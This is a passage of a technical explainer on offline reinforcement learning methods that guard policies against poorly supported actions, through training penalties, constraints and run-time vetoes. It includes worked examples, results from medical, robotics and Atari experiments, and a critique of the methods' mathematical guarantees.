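With N = 10, B keeps its probability of 2 percent and A receives 98 percent. The learner still overestimates B, so it estimates the policy's reward at 1.02 per step when the actual figure is 0.98. But B's lucky records cannot make the policy choose B more often than before. A second version of SPIBB lets the policy lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

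The rule suits settings where current practice is acceptable and the aim is to improve on it where the data allow. But it requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a company may know if it logged its own software's decisions. A hospital has to estimate them from its doctors' choices, and those estimates are least reliable for rare treatments. Counting also fails with detailed patient states, for the reasons given earlier. The three medical methods, OGSRL, CORMPO and GORMPO, do not copy the behaviour policy in this way.

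### Ending imagined trajectories

Some methods first learn a dynamics model and then train the policy on rollouts, which are trajectories the model imagines. The policy can then exploit errors in the model as well as errors in the Q-values. Kidambi and colleagues dealt with this in their 2020 method MOReL by changing the imagined world. Any flagged pair leads to an artificial halt state, from which there is no exit:

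next state = HALT if the guardian flags (s, a), otherwise the model's prediction

reward in HALT = −κ at every step

MOReL's detector is an ensemble of dynamics models, which would not flag B here because every model would correctly predict that the state leads back to itself. Suppose instead that a count or density check flags B. With κ = 1, the halt state has a value of −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. The value of B becomes 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7, below A's value of 10.

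Most of this drop comes from lost future rewards, since B would be worth only 2 even with κ = 0. The penalty matters more in tasks where ordinary rewards are negative, such as when the reward is a negated risk score. There, a halt state worth 0 would be better than continuing, and the policy would learn to seek out flagged actions. To prevent this, κ must make halting worse than anything that could happen in the supported region.

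Halting also stops the model from building further predictions on an unreliable one. However, MOReL treats slightly unusual and wildly unusual actions alike. Later methods, including CORMPO and GORMPO, let the rollout continue and penalize the flagged step instead.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu and colleagues introduced such a charge in their 2020 method MOPO, which deducts an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty. CORMPO, the heart-pump method of Tumay and colleagues, replaces uncertainty with data density:

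r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), with u(s, a) = τ − log p(s, a)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is the threshold. The reward r already includes terms for sudden changes in pump level and for successful weaning, and these terms do not depend on the guardian.

CORMPO's density term lowers the reward for actions below the density threshold but gives common actions above it a bonus, because u is negative there and subtracting it raises the reward. With the threshold at the 35th percentile, as in the experiments on real patients, about 65 percent of ordinary cases get this bonus. Tumay and colleagues intended this, reasoning that the policy should make full use of the model where data are dense.

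In the example, τ is the logarithm of 0.1, so u is −2.28 for A and 1.61 for B. With λ = 2, A's reward rises from 1 to 5.56 and B's falls from 2 to −1.22. The policy selects A, but A's estimated value is 55.6 when its true value is 10.

An inflated value does no harm if every action receives the same bonus, but more common actions receive larger bonuses. Suppose 20 of the 98 A records were instead of a third action, C, which always pays 2. With λ = 2, A's adjusted reward is 5.11 and C's is 3.39. The policy picks A because it is more common, even though C pays twice as much and is well supported by the data.

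GORMPO, the successor by Tumay and colleagues, removes the bonus and limits the penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ′, a), 0))

Here r̂ and ŝ′ are the model's predicted reward and next state. The maximum sets the penalty to zero for every supported pair, so A keeps its reward of 1, C keeps its reward of 2, and the policy picks C over A. The bonus also weakened CORMPO's performance guarantee by an amount that grew with the largest possible bonus. GORMPO's guarantee has no such term.

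Tanh is nearly linear around zero and then levels off at 1, so the penalty can never exceed λ. CORMPO's penalty has no such limit. With a bandwidth of 1, moving a pair from 5 to 10 units away from its neighbours lowers the log-density by 37.5, while the physiological reward only ranges from −2 to 2, so a few extreme cases could dominate training. Capping the penalty also makes it easier to swap density estimators, whose scores have very different scales. In Tumay and colleagues' test on the heart-pump data, the tanh version achieved much better rewards and weaning scores than an uncapped linear penalty.

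A drawback of the limit is that a pair 3 units below the threshold receives practically the same penalty as one 300 units below it, since tanh(3) is already 0.995. For an estimator whose scores differ by thousands, the graded penalty becomes effectively binary.

In training, GORMPO starts from a recorded state, lets the policy choose an action and uses the dynamics model to predict the next state and reward. It then scores the pair, deducts the penalty from the reward and stores the imagined step. Rollouts usually last five steps. Only about 5 percent of the data that train the policy are real, so the guardian adjusts nearly everything the policy learns from.

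A penalty works only if it outweighs the apparent benefit of the flagged action. B's penalty is 0.92 × λ. With λ = 2, B's adjusted reward is 0.15 and the policy picks A. With λ = 1, B's adjusted reward is 1.08 and the policy still picks B, even though the guardian correctly flagged it.

The log alone is not enough to choose a suitable λ. The theoretical formula for it contains a constant that describes how quickly the model's errors grow as data thin out, and nobody can measure that constant directly. For each task, Tumay and colleagues tested six values for 100 simulated episodes each. They chose weights between 0.1 and 0.4 for the heart-pump task. At these weights, a small gain in apparent reward, on a scale 4 points wide, could offset the penalty for a flagged step. They report that results changed little with λ, but this finding also comes from simulations, and the simulator for patients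 is itself a model learned from hospital records.

### Limiting how often the policy leaves the data

A constraint lets the designer set the permitted amount of unfamiliar behaviour directly. OGSRL, the sepsis method of Yan and colleagues, gives every pair a cost g of 1 if the guardian flags it and 0 otherwise. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[Σ γʰ · g(s_h, a_h)] ≤ c̄

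The left side is the expected number of flagged steps, where a flagged step h steps ahead counts as γʰ, and c̄ is the budget that limits this number. The medical limits on oxygen saturation and urine output are further constraints of the same form. Better predicted health cannot make up for flagged steps over the budget, whereas it could if everything were added up in a single reward.

If the policy in the example picks B with probability p, its discounted count is p / (1 − 0.9) = 10p, so a budget of 0.1 allows p to be at most 0.01. Because B looks better than A, the optimiser uses the whole budget and picks B 1 percent of the time, which earns 0.99 per step. A fixed penalty per flagged step could not produce this mixture reliably. B appears to be worth 1 more than A, so the policy would pick B at every step if the penalty were below 1 and A at every step if it were above 1. A constraint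 in effect adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the budget.

Yan and colleagues would ideally require a patient's whole trajectory to stay within the data with high probability. Most safe learning algorithms cannot handle that condition, so Yan and colleagues limit the expected number of flagged steps instead. The probability of at least one flagged step is never greater than this number. Discounting weakens this link because later steps count less. With γ = 0.9, a flagged step at the end of an 18-step stay counts as only 0.17, compared with 0.84 when γ = 0.99. Yan and colleagues therefore advise a discount factor close to 1.

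The budget is also an average over patients. A policy that takes no flagged actions for 99 of 100 patients, but takes one at every step for the last patient, has an average cost of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. It meets the same budget as a policy that spreads the risk evenly across patients.

OGSRL solves this problem with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the best change that keeps the cost within budget. If the policy is already over budget, CPO first reduces the cost. OGSRL trains the policy in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. The budget therefore limits the flagged steps that the simulator predicts, and real patients may respond differently.

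Yan and colleagues also tested their guardian with TRPO, which takes similar small steps but has no constraints on cost. There, flagged pairs receive a large negative reward, so the same detector can serve as either a constraint or a penalty.

### Lowering values in the backup

The same paper combines the guardian with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which needs no simulated patients. In guarded CQL, the backup target for a recorded step is

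y = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with Q(s′, a′) replaced by −M if the guardian flags (s′, a′)

The action a′ comes from the current policy, and M is a large number. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for treatment policies, includes guarded CQL as one of its standard methods for learning from fixed records.

The replacement lowers the value of the step before the flagged pair but does not change the flagged pair's own Q-value. Suppose M = 100 and the policy currently picks B. The target for A becomes 1 − 90 = −89, and the target for B becomes 2 − 90 = −88. Both targets drop sharply, but B's is still higher by 1, so the replacement alone would not make the policy switch to A.

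The correction has to come from CQL's penalty, which lowers B's estimated value, and only two records of B offset it. If the penalty's weight is large enough, B's estimate falls below A's and the policy mostly picks A.

The guardian affects the policy's choice one decision before the flagged action. Suppose one drug leads to a state where the policy would continue with a well-recorded dose, while another leads to a state where it would choose a flagged dose. The replacement greatly lowers the value of the second drug, so the policy learns to avoid that drug. To suppress the flagged dose itself, a designer must also ban it when the policy picks an action, or train that dose's Q-value towards −M.

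### Which methods need a dynamics model

The table shows what each method does when the detector correctly flags B.

| Method | Effect on B | Share of steps with B | True reward per step | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | None | 100% | 0 | No |
| Discrete BCQ, τ = 0.3 | Leaves the maximum | 0% | 1 | No |
| SPIBB, N = 10 | Keeps its old probability | 2% | 0.98 | No |
| MOReL, κ = 1 | Leads to the halt state | 0% | 1 | Yes |
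| CORMPO, λ = 2 | Reward falls to −1.22 | 0% | 1 | Yes |
| GORMPO, λ = 2 | Reward falls to 0.15 | 0% | 1 | Yes |
| OGSRL, c̄ = 0.1 | Uses up a budget | 1% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Guarded CQL | CQL's term lowers its value | Depends on α | Depends on α | No |

The entries in the last column differ because penalties, halt states and visit counts influence the policy only when flagged state-action pairs occur in the training data, and a log by definition contains few of them. A dynamics model supplies the missing pairs by simulating what the policy would do. BCQ, SPIBB and guarded CQL don't need simulated pairs because they act inside the backup, which already considers unlogged actions.

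A dynamics model lets the learner examine whole courses of treatment that nobody has tried, but it is also another source of error.

### What happens when the detector is wrong

The methods respond differently to false alarms, which are flags on supported actions. In the log with the third action C, C makes up 20 percent of the steps and has a true reward of 2. If the guardian wrongly flags C, a filter removes it and the policy chooses A, for a reward of 1 per step. MOReL gives the same result. SPIBB keeps C at 20 percent and B at 2 percent, for an average reward of 1.18. OGSRL allows C only within its budget, for an average of at most 1.01.

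GORMPO's result depends on how far C's log-density falls below the threshold. With λ = 2, C remains the best choice as long as the gap is less than about 0.55. A graded penalty can thus still allow a wrongly flagged action to be chosen if it narrowly misses the threshold and is clearly better than the alternatives. A correctly flagged action that looks equally good can be chosen just as easily, because the penalty doesn't account for whether the apparent benefit is real.

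The methods differ much less in how they handle misses, the unsupported actions that the guardian passes. If the guardian passes B in the two-action log, the filter keeps it, SPIBB treats it as a well-recorded action, MOReL lets the rollout continue, GORMPO deducts nothing and OGSRL counts no cost. In each case, the policy picks B at every step and earns 0. A larger penalty or a smaller budget doesn't help, because neither applies to an unflagged action.

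Guarded CQL and CORMPO keep some protection. In guarded CQL, the conservative term does not depend on the guardian, so it still pushes B down. In CORMPO, the bonus that caused a problem with C now helps. If the detector wrongly places B exactly at the threshold, B keeps its reward of 2, but A has an adjusted reward of 5.56 with its bonus. Removing the bonus stopped GORMPO from distorting choices between supported actions, but made it more dependent on exactly where the threshold is set.

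A detector can also fail by giving every action the same verdict. On the heart-pump data, the penalties from GORMPO's VAE and diffusion model stayed at zero during training, so those guardians had no effect. In a simulated hopping task, the diffusion model's scores were so low that, according to Tumay and colleagues, the penalty saturated near its maximum. They suggest that the high penalty may have kept the policy close to the data.

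A truly constant penalty could not do that. If GORMPO deducts 2 from every action in the two-action example, A is worth −1 per step and B is worth 0, so the policy picks B again. The penalty must differ between actions to change that choice. In the hopping task, where a fall ends the episode, a constant deduction could also make it more or less attractive to keep going, regardless of data support.

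The other methods respond differently when the detector flags every action. MOReL sends every action to the halt state, so B still comes out ahead because its immediate reward is higher. OGSRL has no policy that meets its budget. Discrete BCQ can't flag every action, since the most common one always has a ratio of 1. SPIBB returns the behaviour policy, which leaves current practice unchanged.

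## What happens when the guardian vetoes actions as the policy runs?

A guardian that works only during training shapes the policy and then plays no further part. A run-time guardian checks every decision. The policy proposes an action a in the current state s, the guardian scores it, and the system carries out

a, if the guardian accepts (s, a); otherwise a replacement

A run-time guardian can protect a policy that someone else trained, without retraining it. It also scores the states that actually occur, whereas the guardians in OGSRL and GORMPO score states predicted by a model. *GEM* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing among candidate actions, points out that the selection rule used in deployment directly controls how often a system tries unsupported actions.

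When the guardian vetoes an action at run time, the hard part is finding a replacement. A filter used during training can just delete a flagged action, but a moving car still has to be controlled, and a patient still needs a treatment decision, even if that decision is to give no drug.

### Choosing a replacement

The simplest option is to let the policy propose several actions and carry out the best one that the guardian accepts. This needs no second controller, but it fails if the guardian flags every candidate. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related rule. If the policy's usual action fails a check, the system adds noise to it to create alternatives, then picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The rejected action remains a candidate, so the system may still carry it out.

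The guardian can also replace a vetoed action with the nearest one it accepts. This preserves most of the original action, which makes sense for a dose slightly above the usual range. But a small change in an action can have a large effect. If a car must swerve sharply to miss an obstacle and the guardian accepts only gentle steering, the nearest accepted action is a gentle swerve, and the car hits the obstacle. Braking would be further from the proposed action but much better. The filter for robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore searches for a nearby action that it can certify as safe, and switches to a backup policy if it finds none.

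A backup policy is a separate controller that someone has to build. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot's backup policy learns from demonstrations of corrective moves and takes over when an action looks risky or poorly supported. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a conventional optimiser as the backup for a power network. It sets the takeover threshold using states where the learned policy does worse than a reference policy. The designer can then choose what share of these critical states the guardian may miss, which a threshold set at a percentile of ordinary data does not allow. This method requires a reference policy and an environment in which to compare the two policies.

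Finally, the system can ask a human, who may be able to handle situations that no controller was built for. But the human has to be available, and the system needs a safe way to wait. The navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025) first tries to back up or turn away from what it does not recognise, and stops to call for help only after several failed attempts.

### How a veto can break a good policy

A Q-value estimates the return if the policy's own later actions are carried out. If a guardian replaces some of them, the estimate is for a sequence of actions that will not be carried out.

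Suppose a car is behind a slow truck. The learned policy would pull out into the oncoming lane and then accelerate hard to pass, while the backup policy would stay behind the truck and hold its speed. Pulling out is common in the data, but accelerating that hard is not, so the guardian accepts the first action and replaces the second with the backup's choice. The car is now in the oncoming lane, level with the truck and holding its speed.

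Let the first step bring no reward. The second brings 10 for a completed overtake, 4 for staying behind the truck and −20 for being stranded in the oncoming lane. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Controller | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | Pull out | Accelerate hard | 9 |
| Backup policy alone | Stay behind | Hold speed | 3.6 |
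| Learned policy with veto | Pull out | Hold speed | −18 |

The combination does far worse than either policy alone, even though the learned policy's Q-values were correct and the guardian correctly flagged the acceleration as unusual. The mistake was starting to pull out when the guardian would block the car from finishing the maneuver.

The learner can avoid this if it puts the replacement into the Bellman backup:

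Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, φ(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the policy would propose next, and φ(s′, a′) is the action the system would carry out after the guardian's check. The value of pulling out is now 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so the policy stays behind the truck and earns 3.6 instead of starting an overtake that it cannot complete.

If the policy also learns from its own experience, the same rule applies to the actions recorded in that experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the Q-values on the executed action, because otherwise the learner attributes that action's results to the one the policy proposed.

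*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and run under the same filter can perform as well as the best safe policy. The result requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. A guardian based on data support does not meet this condition, because it also blocks harmless actions that are unfamiliar. The paper also describes "chattering", in which the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides, and the system oscillates. Earlier studies observed this when a policy did not take its filter into account.

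Training with the filter has drawbacks too. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that different rejected proposals can lead to the same executed action, so the learner gets no information about which was better. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. Changing the guardian's threshold after training can also bring back the mismatch, because the policy has learned to work with the old threshold.

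### Atari games with and without matching Q-values

In *Guardian*, Cai and colleagues test this mismatch in a setting that mixes offline data with online play. Their rule-based guardian replaces a forbidden move with the nearest permitted one, and the system stores only the executed move for training. A guardian with a novelty score has the same problem of matching Q-values to executed actions. Cai and colleagues address it with "guarded backups", which consider only permitted actions in the next state.

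Across 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of online play per game, the method had a mean score of 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best competing method, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The medians were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.23, so the higher mean reflects large gains in some games more than a general improvement.

The more useful evidence comes from six games in which Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method:

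| Game | No guardian | Veto without guarded backups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 172 | 193 | 286 |
| Breakout | 434 | 416 | 562 |
| CrazyClimber | 102,264 | 108,962 | 124,632 |
| Freeway | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Jamesbond | 862 | 932 | 1,276 |
| Qbert | 13,867 | 13,478 | 17,464 |

The veto alone did slightly worse than no guardian in Breakout and Qbert. It helped in the other four games, but by less than a third as much as the full method. In a separate comparison in the same paper, however, a veto alone raised the Qbert score from 10,217 to 12,386, so the two small losses may be due to chance. The full method did considerably better than a veto alone in both comparisons.

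Even in the full method, the Q-values don't exactly reflect how the system acts. Suppose the policy gives a forbidden move a probability of 0.6 and two permitted moves, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If B is nearest to the forbidden move, the system replaces that move with B, so it carries out B 70 percent of the time. The guarded backup instead rescales the permitted probabilities to 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B. "Nearest" is also a doubtful idea for joystick commands, since the distance between "fire" and "left" depends on how the programmer encodes them.

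### A filter learned from a fixed log

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learned a run-time filter entirely from offline data. The filter uses a barrier function B(s), which should be positive in states from which the system can stay safe and negative in the rest. For each recorded step, the training target is

(1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min(ℓ(s), B(s′))

where ℓ(s) measures the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The minimum carries bad news backwards: a state with a comfortable margin gets a low value if the next state is headed for a collision. The target uses only recorded next states, so training never evaluates an unlogged action. Tayal and colleagues also borrow the unequal weighting of errors from implicit Q-learning, which moves the estimate towards the safest recorded outcomes.

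At run time, the filter carries out the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

rate of change of B + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. If κ(B) = B, for example, the barrier value may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and it may not fall at all when it reaches 0. The system can approach the edge of the safe region but has to slow down as it gets closer. To predict how an action changes B, the filter needs a dynamics model, which Tayal and colleagues also learn from the log.

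Tayal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle. A policy that imitated the log completed 48.92 percent of episodes safely. With the filter, it completed 98.28 percent safely, compared with 92.5 to 93.6 percent for three other learned barrier filters. Giving the filter the true dynamics at run time raised the safety rate only to 99.52 percent. But using a learned dynamics model to train the barrier itself lowered the rate to 94.64 percent, so model errors reduced safety more during training than at run time.

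This was an easy test of data support. The log came from 1,500 trajectories with random starting points and random steering over the whole permitted range, so hardly any action was unfamiliar. The imitating policy was also a weak starting point because it had learned from random steering. At run time, the filter searches for a safe action without checking whether the data support it. With a narrower log, it could choose an unfamiliar action for which the dynamics model is wrong. If no permitted action satisfies the condition, the filter relaxes it and carries out an action anyway, although this was rarely necessary in the experiments.

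### Robots that avoid what they cannot predict

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that does check for unfamiliar actions at run time. UNISafe learns a dynamics model from recorded camera images and trains an ensemble of networks to predict the model's next internal state. It counts high disagreement between the networks as a failure, along with visible failures such as a falling block. Unlike the simple ensemble score described earlier, this disagreement measure is designed to separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.

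UNISafe then trains a backup policy inside the model to avoid both kinds of failure. The filter replaces a proposed action if its outcome is too uncertain, or if even the backup policy could not reliably avoid failure afterwards. Because it predicts later outcomes, the filter can intervene while failure is still avoidable, unlike a guardian that scores only the current action. If the backup action is also too uncertain, the robot should stop and ask for human help.

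Seo and colleagues applied the same filter to three policies for a simulated robot arm, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. One policy had learned online, one had learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations, and one had learned offline with a penalty for uncertainty.

| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
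|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Online | Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Online | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 37.6% |
| Offline | None | 36% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| Offline | UNISafe | 41% | 26% | 33% | 60.3% |

The filter greatly reduced failures in all three cases, but for the last two policies, most of the avoided failures became timeouts rather than successes. The offline policy's failures fell by 37 percentage points, while its successes rose by only 5. This would be expected if the filter kept interrupting the policy's plans, although the experiment doesn't show how many of the timeouts have this cause. On a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, the offline policy succeeded 5 percent of the time alone and 41 percent with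 the filter. A veto can therefore greatly help a poor policy even if the policy never trained with it.

Seo and colleagues conclude that a run-time filter protects better than an uncertainty penalty during training. Their comparison is not quite even, because the filter used a classifier trained to recognise failures, and they report results for only one penalty strength.

UNISafe was also tested on a real robot playing Jenga, by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. With UNISafe, 8 percent of the replays failed, compared with 82 percent with the filter that accounted only for visible failures. A replay cannot adapt to a filter's corrections, so this test measures how well the filter prevents a collapse but not whether the robot can still finish the game.

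### A flag for the doctor

Yan and colleagues use their sepsis treatment guardian only to constrain training. They argue that correcting actions in real time, as shielding does, is infeasible in medicine.

The argument is convincing for automatic replacement, because no existing controller could safely take over a patient's treatment whenever the guardian vetoes an action. But OGSRL only recommends treatment, and its data are divided into four-hour steps. That leaves plenty of time to compute a density score and warn the doctor that the records contain few similar cases. The doctor's judgement would then serve as the backup policy. The warning would also reflect the patient's actual condition, which may differ from anything the simulator produced during training.

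Such a flag would be useful only if it were rare and described the treatment as unfamiliar rather than dangerous. It would have to be rare because false alarms add up over a patient's stay. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such alarms can prompt a system to defer or halt but cannot guarantee safety.

A flag also would not remove the mismatch seen in the overtaking example. A recommendation at eight o'clock may be good only if the doctor also follows the one at noon. Doctors will reject some recommendations whether or not a guardian flags them, so the mismatch exists even without a guardian at run time. The system could reduce it by showing the planned next steps with the current dose, and by flagging that dose if the plan depends on an unfamiliar treatment later.

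## What do the mathematical guarantees promise, and on what assumptions?

The theorems for OGSRL, the sepsis method, bound how often a patient's treatment goes outside the data and how far predicted outcomes can be from real ones. The theorems for CORMPO and GORMPO, the heart-pump methods, compare a policy's return (its total discounted reward) in the penalised model with its return in reality. Some of these theorems need corrections, and most of the bounds are too wide to be informative with realistic numbers.

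### Does the fitted region stay inside the support?

OGSRL's Theorem 1 is about the polynomial region that the guardian fits around N recorded state-action pairs. The region may leave out a share αc of them. A smaller share, α, is what an ideal region would leave out if the optimiser knew the true distribution. Yan and colleagues state that for a suitable polynomial degree

Pr(fitted region is not inside the support) ≤ exp(−2N²(αc − α))

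A region inside the support contains no unsupported pairs, so the theorem limits misses (unsupported pairs that are accepted) but not false alarms (supported pairs that are rejected). Even a region containing only a single supported point would satisfy the theorem.

With a gap αc − α of 0.01, the formula gives 95 percent confidence after only 13 samples. That is hard to believe for sepsis data, where each pair consists of 15 numbers.

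The proof in the paper's appendix leads to a different formula, exp(−2N(αc − α)²), which squares the gap αc − α rather than N. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share measured in a sample is likely to differ from the true share. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Linear-Programming with Error-Bound Induced Constraints* (2022) applies the same inequality to a different problem and also squares the gap but not the sample size. The corrected formula requires about 15,000 samples instead of 13. Halving the gap to 0.005 raises this to about 60,000, more than the roughly 50,000 pairs that Yan and colleagues consider practical for the polynomial optimisation.

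A small example confirms that the printed exponent is wrong. Suppose the ideal region excludes 1 percent of the true distribution, and the fitted region may exclude at most 2 percent of a sample of 30 records. One record is 3.3 percent of the sample, so the ideal region exceeds the limit if any record falls outside it. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, but the printed formula gives less than 1 in 60 million.

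The printed exponent comes from the May 2025 version of the paper. Yan and colleagues' slides for the NeurIPS conference list the guarantees only in words.

Even with the exponent corrected, the proof has two gaps. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the ideal region probably passes the test on the sample. If it does, the fitted region is no larger than the ideal one, because the optimiser picks the smallest region that passes. The proof concludes that the fitted region lies inside the ideal one, but a smaller region can extend outside a larger one. For example, the interval from 0.05 to 0.99 is shorter than the interval from 0.02 to 0.97, but only the first contains 0.98. The second gap is that the argument that the ideal region lies inside the support lets the polynomial degree go to infinity, while a real guardian has a fixed degree.

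A repaired guarantee would have to hold for every region the optimiser might select, because the selection depends on the data. The linear-programming paper handles this kind of problem with a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all candidates. For a guardian, a union bound would still only control how much of the data a region leaves out. Showing that the region doesn't extend into areas without data would take a further argument.

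The proof therefore supports a weaker statement. With about 15,000 independent samples and a gap of 0.01, there is 95 percent confidence that the fitted region is no larger than the ideal one by the optimiser's measure of size. Successive records of one patient are not independent, and the sepsis data contain only 18,923 stays.

### From single steps to whole treatments

Corollary 1 extends the result to a patient's whole treatment. If a policy meets the guardian's budget, the patient stays within the support for all steps up to H with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ is the chance that the fitted region is wrong and β is the chance that a treatment leaves the region. With β = 0.05, about one patient in 20 may leave the region, whereas an error in the region itself affects every patient.

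The corollary's sample size contains the same error as Theorem 1. Hoeffding's inequality would require N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(αc − α)²), and even with that correction, the gap in the proof would remain.

The link between the budget and β is sounder, and a short derivation makes it exact. The budget c̄ caps the expected sum of flagged steps, in which a flag at step h counts as γʰ. If the guardian flags any step up to H, that step adds at least γᴴ to the sum, because γᴴ is the smallest weight among those steps. The expected sum is therefore at least γᴴ times the probability of such a treatment, which gives

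Pr(any flagged step up to H) ≤ c̄ / γᴴ

For the longest sepsis stays, H is 18. With γ = 0.99, γ¹⁸ is about 0.835, so keeping the risk at 5 percent requires a budget of at most 0.05 × 0.835, or about 0.042.

Yan and colleagues instead set the budget equal to β and argue that this works if γ is close enough to 1. A budget of 0.05 would allow a risk of up to 6 percent here, if every flagged step came at the end. Their argument relies on flagged steps after H to make up for the discounting, but there are no more steps once a stay has ended.

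A larger problem is that the budget applies to simulated patients. Yan and colleagues call their argument for extending the limit to real patients heuristic, but it can be made precise if the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose that, anywhere in the support, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 1 percentage point. Over 18 steps, these errors can add at most 18 points, so a simulated risk of 5 percent could mean a real risk of up to 23 percent. Even an error of 1 point per step would be remarkably accurate for a model of 13 changing features.

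### How far off can OGSRL's predicted results be?

Theorem 2 bounds the difference between a policy's predicted and true totals, for the reward or for any of the medical costs:

|predicted total − true total| ≤ ε_k + ε_H

The term ε_k comes from errors in the simulator, and ε_H covers everything after step H, when the patient's state may be outside the range covered by the data. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, which is only 70 percent if β and δ are both 5 percent.

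If r_max is the largest possible reward per step, the second term is

ε_H = r_max · γᴴ⁺¹ · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)²

The largest possible total is r_max / (1 − γ). Since rewards cannot be negative in this setting, two totals can never differ by more than that. For H = 18 and r_max = 1, the numbers are:

| Discount factor | Largest budget for a 5% risk | Largest possible total | ε_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.43 |
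| 0.9 | 0.0075 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.042 | 100 | 8,344 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the error is more than 80 times the largest error that could occur. A discount factor close to 1 makes the budget easier to meet but makes this bound too loose to be useful. A longer horizon would tighten the bound, but ε_H falls below 100 only after 460 steps, or about 77 days of treatment. A theorem designed for stays that end after 18 steps could drop ε_H altogether.

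The first term, ε_k, shrinks as the dataset grows, but very slowly. For the sepsis data it is proportional to

b^ζ + √(ln(1/δ) / (N · b²⁸))

where b is the bandwidth of the kernel density estimate and ζ, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the true density is. The exponent 28 counts the 13 features before a step, the 13 after it and the two doses. A small bandwidth reduces the first part but inflates the second. With b = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, bringing the second part down to 0.1 would take about 80 billion records. The theorem then multiplies the sum by a constant that nobody knows. The constant grows as the data get sparser, because the proof assumes that the density never falls below some minimum inside the support and divides by that minimum.

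Theorem 3 builds on these error terms. The optimiser works with a stricter medical limit in the simulator than the policy must meet in reality. If this safety margin is at least ε_s + ε_k + ε_H, the policy meets the real limit. Its reward is also within ε_r + 2ε_k + 2ε_H of the best possible, where ε_r is how far the optimiser falls short of the best solution in the simulator.

The printed definition of ε_s wrongly allows a policy far above the cost limit to count as "ε_s-safe", because it requires only that the absolute difference between the policy's cost and the limit be at least ε_s for some constraint. The theorem makes sense if ε_s is the most by which the optimiser may overshoot the stricter limit. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the margin subtracted from the original limit would have to be thousands of times larger than that limit. The stricter limit would then be negative, and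 no policy could meet it.

The near-optimality claim should also be read more narrowly. The theorem compares the policy with the best safe policy of any kind, including policies that use treatments missing from the data. No offline method can guarantee near-optimality by that standard, because the data contain no outcomes for the missing treatments. Yan and colleagues' abstract describes the result as closeness to the best policy "supported by the data", which a theorem of this kind could support.

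### GORMPO's bound on the true return

GORMPO's Theorem 4.5 limits how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the penalised model. Tumay and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The reward is never larger than r_max in size, so no return is larger than V_max = r_max / (1 − γ).
- The model's error in predicting the next state is at most C · u + ε_model. Here u is the expected unfamiliarity of the predicted step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is a constant.
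- The estimated log-density is off by at most ε_density for every possible pair of next state and action.
- The predicted reward is off by at most ε_reward for every state and action.

Then, for any policy,

true return ≥ penalised return − (γ · V_max · ε_model + λ · ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ)

with the penalty weight λ set to γ · V_max · C.

The proof replaces the real world with the model one step at a time. Each replacement changes the return by at most the reward error plus γ · V_max times the model's error at that step. The second assumption expresses the model's error in terms of unfamiliarity, and the penalty subtracts just enough to cover it. The remaining errors can occur at every step, and their discounted sum produces the factor 1 / (1 − γ).

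At γ = 0.99, the density term equals 99 · C · ε_density · V_max, which exceeds the largest possible return unless C · ε_density is below about 0.01. With C = 1, the estimated density would have to be within about 1 percent of the true density everywhere. If C · ε_density is above about 0.02, the bound guarantees nothing, because even a policy with the best possible penalised return could have the worst possible true return. The model error, ε_model, also has to be below about 0.01 to keep its term from exceeding the largest possible return.

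A method can work well even if its bound is loose, because the proof allows for an error at every step, always in the harmful direction and with the worst possible effect. But then the theorem can't explain why the method works when it does.

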